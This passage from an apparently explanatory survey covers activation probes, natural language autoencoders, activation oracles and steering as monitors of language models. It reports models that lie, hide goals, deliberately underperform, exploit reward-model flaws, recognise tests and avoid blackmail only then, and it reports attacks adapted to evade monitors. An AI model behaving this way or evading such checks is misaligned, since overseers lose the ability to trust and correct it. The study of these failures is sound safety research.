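The mean detects the passage in the short prompt but misses it in the long one, where the score is almost the same as for a completely harmless prompt. Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it, because nearly 100,000 small weights still add up.

The maximum has the opposite problem. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores +4, a harmless 200-token prompt has a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, and a 100,000-token one is almost certain to trigger one. A moving average only partly solves this, because a single +4 among scores of −1 still raises it to 1.5. A ten-token mean that includes the same +4 is −0.5, which is below the threshold.

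### Requests for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues compared these designs on requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to monitor because security engineers ask many of the same questions as criminals. For example, someone may have a good reason to ask how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set contained 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts, and 41 conversations that gradually turned into attacks.

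The test sets deliberately differed from the training data. The harmless tests included coding prompts from real users, questions about security, and very long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, that combined a coding request with several public code repositories. The attacks included similar long prompts containing a harmful request, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had adapted to avoid detection.

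To choose thresholds and compare methods, the researchers used a weighted error rate. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The table gives the main results, in percent:

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Adapted attacks missed | Weighted error |
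|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long texts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
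| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 | 2.21 |

As in the worked example, the mean and attention probes missed most long attacks. The moving average caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

MultiMax and rolling attention were new designs. MultiMax has several heads, each with its own learned weights, and adds together the highest token score from each head. It almost eliminated missed attacks in long prompts but raised many more false alarms on long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them. Rolling attention takes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It gave a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms, and the researchers selected it for further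 tests.

Training an ordinary attention probe on long texts worked slightly better than rolling attention but took 22 times the computing resources. A prompt can have up to a million activation vectors, too many to fit in the chips' memory at once. The new designs avoid most of the extra computation because they can be trained on short prompts alone.

The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs, try about 2,500 probe designs. It closed about half the gap between the attention probe and perfect performance. Its final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, and it also produced a version of MultiMax during the search.

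Whether these probes do better than a language model depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. The two larger Gemini classifiers have a lower weighted error than any of the probes in the table. But if missed attacks count one-fifth as heavily, the rolling attention probe has an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe's threshold can be adjusted to suit the new weighting, whereas the language models' verdicts stay the same. With the adjusted threshold, the probe flags only 0.2% of ordinary prompts but misses 17% of short attacks and 70% of adapted ones.

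The best results came from a cascade, the combination of probe and language model mentioned earlier. A prompt passes if its probe score is below a lower threshold, and the system treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges everything in between. The study's main text gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8%, while an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can make fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

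These results informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well probes would catch a harmful reply as the model writes it.

Attackers who adapt to the defences remain a largely unsolved problem. Rolling attention missed 42% of the adapted attacks and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks, and they cite recent work arguing that doing so may be extremely difficult or even impossible.

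### High-stakes conversations

Some properties depend on a whole conversation, unlike a request for a cyberattack, which may occupy one short passage. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as when someone wants medical or investment advice. Probes that combined tokens using attention or a plain mean were among the best for this task, while a probe that read only the last token did consistently badly.

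GPT-4o wrote the conversations used to train the probes, which read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The tests used six other datasets, including medical records and conversations between doctors and patients. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of classifiers built from medium-sized language models, but the probes used about a millionth as much compute.

The best probe, however, caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to work alone if false alarms directly affect users. A probe could still act as a first filter. It catches many more cases at a higher false positive rate, and a slower check can then remove some of the false alarms.

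In their version of a cascade, a language model judges the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, and the system averages the two scores. Consulting a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 40% of cases worked as well as using it alone on every case. Combining the scores helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests the two make somewhat different mistakes.

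Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It classified a message about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". Probes improved with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where they would run. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so the probes may have partly learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

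### Lies

Lies are harder to label, because a statement that is a lie from one model can be an honest mistake from another. Researchers usually define a lie as a statement the model believes is false, so they have to infer what it believes from its behaviour, its training or its written reasoning.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a linear probe for deception, trained on contrasting pairs of prompts. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

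A probe may also learn to recognise one kind of lie and miss another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these subjects worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed a correct answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

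A single probe trained on all the kinds of lie did well on all of them, so the activations contained a shared signal that narrower training had missed. Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer to another kind of lie by comparing its weights with those of a probe trained on that kind, after adjusting for how much the activations vary in each direction. This comparison needs labelled examples of the other kind, so an operator can't use it for kinds of lie that nobody has thought of.

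Most of these tests involve models that lie because a prompt encourages them to. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something. One of them treated the user as a woman. It used feminine endings when translating a sentence about going to a bakery into French, but when the user asked, it denied having any information about their gender. The model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, which is evidence that the denial was a lie.

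The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On models prompted to lie, the median score for detectors that used activations or output probabilities was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82. This comparison favours reading the reasoning, because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

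Existing tests often lack even this much evidence. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or repeat it without any sense that it is false. In either case, a detector would be right to raise no alarm, but the test would count this as an error. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field doesn't yet have the needed examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

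Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to improve transfer with much more training data. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In many transcripts, a model gives a true or false answer, and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" Nearly all the falsehoods contradict either earlier text in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on what a particular model believes.

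To monitor an agent, the software adds a follow-up question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in the answer "Yes" and then "No", and the difference between the probe's two scores shows how suspicious the step is. This takes slightly more compute than reading existing activations, because the model has to process the added text.

The main tests used two collections of simulated computer tasks, in which some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The strongest probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on the two collections, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors, which could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The advantage was clearer at a 1% false positive rate, where one probe's detection rate for suspicious steps by the Qwen3.5-397B agent was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that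 of a text monitor built from Kimi K3. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used to test it, so these detection rates may be somewhat too high. On the first collection, the probes' performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

The probes also worked better than earlier ones on models trained to hide a goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven models from Cooney's group and trained an eighth. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at maths. These scores can't be compared directly with Cooney's, because the AUROC doesn't require a threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a monitor could identify from the model's reasoning, and honest answers where the same monitor found nothing suspicious.

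A much simpler method did about as well on these eight models. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to an admission and a denial in answer to the follow-up question. Its median AUROC was 0.913, and the most flexible probe's was 0.908.

The eighth model shows why a probe might miss a hidden goal. When its instructions said the user was a business customer, the model recommended a fictional cloud company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false positive rate. When the instructions said the user was on a free plan, the model stopped promoting the company, and the probe caught only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when the user is on a free plan. A test before deployment could therefore miss a goal that is active only in situations the testers don't try.

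Models and attackers can sometimes evade these monitors. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that most of the models they tested have some control over their own activations.

### From a score to an alarm

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms, because harmful requests are usually rare. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the monitor raised 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Suppose that this monitor is a probe, and that a slower check examines every request it flags and keeps 90% of the true alarms but only 1% of the false ones:

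| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | 81 | about 100 | about 45% |

The slower check runs on only about 1% of requests and makes the alarms much more useful, but nine more attacks go undetected. This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, but both may flag the same harmless question about a security flaw. If the slower check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and only 4% of the final alarms would be real.

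Agents create a further problem because a monitor may check them many times during a single task. If each check has a false positive rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) argues that operators should measure false alarms per task or per user request, since that is the level at which false alarms affect people.

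Setting a reliable threshold also requires enough independent harmless examples. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless tasks, the chance that the true false positive rate is above 5% is 0.95^m. Getting this chance below 5% requires at least 59 tasks, and even then the guarantee holds only if future tasks resemble them. One of Gao's four tests, which involved an agent using a web browser, had only 23 suitable tasks. No threshold met the required standard, so the monitor raised no alarms.

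In another test, a monitor had to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions it had read in the result of a tool call. The agent attempted each case ten times. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The main activation probe and a combined monitor raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases, with thresholds meant to limit these to 10%, probably because the new cases differed from those used to set the thresholds.

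### What activations add to the visible text

Gao compared monitors that used only the text available at that moment with monitors that also used activations. The table shows the share of bad cases the monitors caught at thresholds intended to allow false alarms in 5% or 10% of harmless cases. In the refusal test, a bad case is a request that the model will refuse.

| Task | 5%, text only | 5%, text and activations | 10%, text only | 10%, text and activations |
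|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise high-stakes messages | 37.8% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 74.2% |
| Predict refusals | 61.3% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 78.2% |
| Predict obedience to malicious instructions | 5.3% | 2.6% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Predict failures by a browser agent | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Adding activations helped most on high-stakes messages, where the text monitor used only simple features of the wording. At the 10% setting, though, the gain on that task was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The text monitor for refusals was stronger because it also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model, yet activations still helped. Some requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data, but the improvement remained after Gao removed them. Activations added nothing useful for agents facing malicious instructions.

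Gao also points out that a model computes its activations from the text it receives, so someone with the complete text, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could derive any information in the activations. A probe that scores better than one particular text monitor therefore doesn't prove that the activations contain information missing from the text. The information can still be much easier to find in the activations, or take much less computing power to find there.

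A strong text monitor can remove much of a probe's advantage. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), two text monitors had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996 when judging whether complete responses were safe, compared with 0.965 to 0.982 for probes. The results were closer when the monitors judged responses as the model wrote them. A rolling probe caught 91% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while the better text monitor caught 95% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

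Fayyazi and colleagues found a similarly uncertain advantage for internal readouts when predicting whether agents would give false reports. Their combination of readouts had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.816 for a text classifier trained on the same labels, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model that read the agents' reasoning without being trained on those labels scored only 0.675. Much of the apparent benefit of using activations may therefore come from training a monitor on relevant examples.

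Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the answer. In one task, a user asked whether someone in a story had behaved badly and hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's response. They trained some monitors on activations from the original run and others on activations from a new run of the same model, for which they paraphrased the text, pasted the whole conversation into one message or added a system prompt.

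With Qwen3-14B, the monitor that used the original run had an AUROC of 0.96. The monitors that used the reformatted message and the added system prompt both scored 0.95, and the one that used the paraphrase scored 0.88. Across two tasks and up to four models, using the original run improved on the best alternative by at most 0.014. The benefit was larger when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour.

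The models in these tests gave one-word answers with no written reasoning, so the result may not apply to long agent tasks. It still suggests that an operator who didn't save the activations could recover most of their value by running the transcript through the same model again, although small numerical differences between servers could affect the scores.

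## Audit reports from tools that translate activations into words

A probe scores one property that its builders chose in advance. Someone investigating a strange transcript may not know which property to look for, and would learn more from a written description of the activations. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write such descriptions, activation oracles answer questions about activations, and the Jacobian lens produces lists of words. Most of the evidence about these tools comes from audits, in which people or AI agents examine a model for hidden faults, often before its release.

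### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the pair as follows:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its residual-stream vector h at one token, usually in a layer past the middle.
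2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token. The verbalizer then writes a description, up to about 500 tokens long.
3. Give the reconstructor the description but not h. It produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of h.
4. Compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to small errors.

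Unmodified copies wrote nonsense at first because they had never been given an activation in a prompt. To train both models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" where each passage stopped. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

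The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

Practice alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training favours informative descriptions, because the reconstructor has nothing else to work from. "This is a history text" would fit too many activations to allow a good reconstruction. But no step checks whether the description is true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such an invention can still help the reconstructor, because it points to roughly the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. On average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction most, but removing a false claim related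 to the text worsened it more than removing an unrelated false one.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how precisely a description fits its activation, using one NLA's reconstructor to rank descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the right description above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so it may have done no better than chance on these pairs. The test was small, and it treated the NLA's own descriptions as true.

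The two models could also develop a private code that people misread. Neither study found much sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected the reconstructions. But in some early runs without the practice stage, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

### Asking questions and listing words

An activation oracle answers a question about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles by fine-tuning copies of the model under study. The input is a question in plain English, the number of a layer, and one or more activation vectors from that layer. The prompt contains a placeholder for each vector, and the software adds the vector to the oracle's residual stream at that position. Training used about a million examples of three kinds:

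- questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone they asked for
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the passage the activations came from

The researchers knew the right answer to every example, so this training does reward accuracy, but only on questions like these. It doesn't teach an oracle to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles often guess wrongly. The question can also suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian might say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation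 and answer from that text, so a correct answer doesn't show that it read anything else in the activation.

The Jacobian lens doesn't need a second language model. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change to the residual stream at token t would change the final layer's vector at that token and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

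J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last step, the matrix W_U that turns a vector into a score for every token:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h)

The lens outputs a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging the calculation over prompts captures this general tendency, whereas the result from a single prompt would partly reflect how the model was using a concept at that moment. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens listed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

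The lens can name only concepts that fit in one token, and it doesn't show how they relate. Its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The parts of an activation that it can express account for at most a tenth of the variance, and the researchers warn that a well-practised bad habit might not appear in those parts at all. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for an improved version that discards noisy parts of the average. Nobody knows how well the lens works on small models, though the title of one forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports a failure on GPT-2, a small, old model.

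### Tests with known answers

Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on models trained to keep a secret. One set of models gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool with access to a model's internals. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Prompting alone also worked well, and on one of the three kinds of secret, getting the model to complete a phrase like "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

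Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs improved on five tests as training progressed, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers expect that a language model reading the full text would do well on all five, so these results don't show that NLAs reveal anything the text doesn't.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, in 32 wordings, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The advantage may be small for stronger models, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from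 the text alone.

Another of their tests is close to MAD's underlying question of why a model gave a particular answer. They marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and selected cases where Qwen answered incorrectly. A judge then read an NLA description and had to decide whether the mark had caused the error. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and better NLA designs didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

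Some abilities got worse with more training, including identifying a book's period, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Adding a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones for the last 50 rounds made checkable claims considerably more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge also can't check claims about the model's own reasoning, the claims an auditor most needs.

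### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers saw the same early signs in four other transcripts, each with a different language, so they suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. They later found such examples.

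That discovery is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the NLA. Results from a second tool, the Jacobian lens, matched the NLA's less well, showing no words specific to Russian before "vodka". The lens may have missed something, or the NLA may have inferred more than the activations contained.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the question, and they influenced the answer more than the calculator's result did. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the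 model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

In both cases, people noticed the odd behaviour before they used the NLA, so the reports show that the tool can help explain a known problem. They give no miss rate, because nobody knows how many other problems the descriptions left out.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

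In the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass an audit and still misbehave in use. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response and had a language model grade each description. They counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 clearly referred to a test.

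By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. The method flagged two of 50 internal programming sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

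The model's belief cannot be observed, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences could have been due to chance.

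The Jacobian lens gave similar results with a simple score based on how strongly it listed "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. The score responded to both changes in the same way. It also separated the moments that an NLA had flagged from other moments with an AUROC of 0.853. This agreement makes it less likely that the awareness was an artifact of the NLA, but both tools could still miss the same things.

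Removing concepts gives stronger evidence that they matter. In a test that tempts a model to blackmail an executive, researchers removed the lens directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Recognising the test had therefore prevented some bad behaviour.

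The NLA also missed some cases in the blackmail test. On Opus 4.6, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly said it suspected a test. One reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations but not for estimating how often the model believes it is in one.

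### An automated auditor

A benchmark with a planted fault gives a success rate. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included made-up documents about a fictional research paper that listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind these habits.

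Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. When the agent could search the text used for the model's initial training, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

The researchers also had prior evidence about which layer to use, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would lack. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, their explanations mentioned some of the biases but not the reward model.

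The Jacobian lens team ran a different benchmark, in which an agent judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was computing in six transcripts. An agent with the lens did about as well as one with an NLA on four transcripts and much worse on the other two. The correct answers came from the NLA study, so the benchmark can't show whether the NLA was right.

### From a description to an alarm

Cost limits how these tools could work during a run:

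| Tool | Preparation | Each reading |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | About 576 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model | About 500 generated tokens per activation |
| Activation oracle | 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one | One generated answer per question |
| Jacobian lens | Gradients on 1,000 prompts, with no training | One matrix multiplication per layer, plus the model's usual last step |

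Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript with an NLA would produce about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing needed fewer descriptions because they averaged activations over windows of up to 256 tokens and described each average. Wider windows helped reveal invented facts until the window became longer than the invented passage. Any widening made secret words harder to detect, because they show up mostly at a single point. The best width therefore depends on the type of misbehaviour, which an operator may not know in advance.

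To use these descriptions for monitoring, an operator would also need a judge to decide whether each one should raise an alarm. The grader in the awareness study agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. That figure measures how well the grader interpreted the descriptions, but it doesn't measure whether they were true.

The operator would then need a threshold for flagging a transcript. Flagging it if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test would be very sensitive, but false alarms would add up, as they do when a monitor checks an agent repeatedly. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and these errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of harmless transcripts. Requiring the same claim at several neighbouring tokens should reduce false alarms, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims are more likely to be true. However,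 this stricter rule would miss content that appears at only one token.

Finally, the operator would have to measure both kinds of error for the whole system, using harmless traffic and known cases of the misbehaviour. As with false alarms, the operator would need at least 59 independent cases to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 5%. The published case studies are unsuitable because there are only a handful and researchers chose them to show what the tools can reveal.

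The Jacobian lens takes so little computation that it could act as a first filter for an NLA. If scores for flagged and unflagged moments follow bell curves of equal width, the published AUROC of 0.853 implies that a filter catching 90% of the moments an NLA would flag would also pass along about 42% of the others. This would cut the NLA's work by somewhat more than half. A score based on more than two words might do better.

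*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs reconstruct activations almost as well after light fine-tuning of the original model, so an operator may not need to train a new NLA after every such update. The operator would still need to test the error rates again, because a description that contains false claims can produce a good reconstruction.

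## Experiments that change a model's activations during a run

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator's software can stop the reply, hold it for a person to check, pass the request to another model, or change the model's activations and let the run continue. Anthropic uses two of these responses with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on frontier AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have another model answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes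 an early figure that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback to another model.

An operator can stop a reply or pass it on without knowing what went wrong inside the model. But to change the activations, which is called steering, the operator needs a direction in activation space that corresponds to the behaviour. The operator must also be able to write activations as well as read them, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot do.

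### Finding a direction

Researchers usually start with two sets of examples that differ in one respect. To find a direction for refusal, *AlphaSteer* (2025) takes activations at the last token of prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activations on refused prompts) − (average activations on answered prompts)

Adding v to the activations on a new prompt should make a refusal more likely. But v includes every average difference between the two sets of prompts, so if the refused prompts are also ruder, v will partly represent rudeness.

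Careful pairing reduces this problem. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 pairs of openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". This gave 10,000 pairs that differed only in the opening. They then used the direction along which the model's activations on these pairs varied most, instead of subtracting averages.

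### Adding, removing and capping

Suppose v has length 1. Then h·v measures how far the activations h lie along v, and there are three common ways to change them:

- Addition moves every case by the same amount: h′ = h + α·v
- Removal sets the component along v to zero: h′ = h − (h·v)·v
- Capping acts only on cases above a limit τ: h′ = h − max(h·v − τ, 0)·v

Here is what each does to two cases when v = (1, 0):

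| Operation | Case with a high value, (3, 4) | Case with a normal value, (0.5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Add −2 along v | (1, 4) | (−1.5, 4) |
| Remove v | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Cap at 1 | (1, 4) | (0.5, 4) |

Addition and capping have the same effect on the high case. On the normal case, addition overshoots to a value the model may rarely produce, while capping changes nothing. Removal is harmless if normal cases are near zero along v, but here it also erases a normal value of 0.5. All three leave the second number at 4, so if the unwanted behaviour also depends on that number, part of it will remain.

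Later layers compute from the altered activations, so a small change at one layer can have large effects in later ones. Researchers usually repeat the change at every token and sometimes at several layers.

### An early attempt to make answers more truthful

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA-7B, a small model that is now several generations old. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 points higher than the model's own answers, so the model seemed to have information that it wasn't using. The method has four steps:

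1. Train a probe on each attention head to separate true answers from false ones, and choose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
2. For each chosen head, find the direction from its average activations on false answers to its average on true ones.
3. As the model replies, shift the head's activations along this direction by 15 times their usual standard deviation.
4. Repeat the shift for every token of the answer.

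Li and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't do well by always declining to comment. The table compares methods that each used 5% of the questions. The last column is the average loss on ordinary web text:

| Method | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 |
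| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 2.10 |
| Steering | 43.5% | 49.1% | 2.48 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | – |
| Examples and steering | 51.4% | 53.5% | – |

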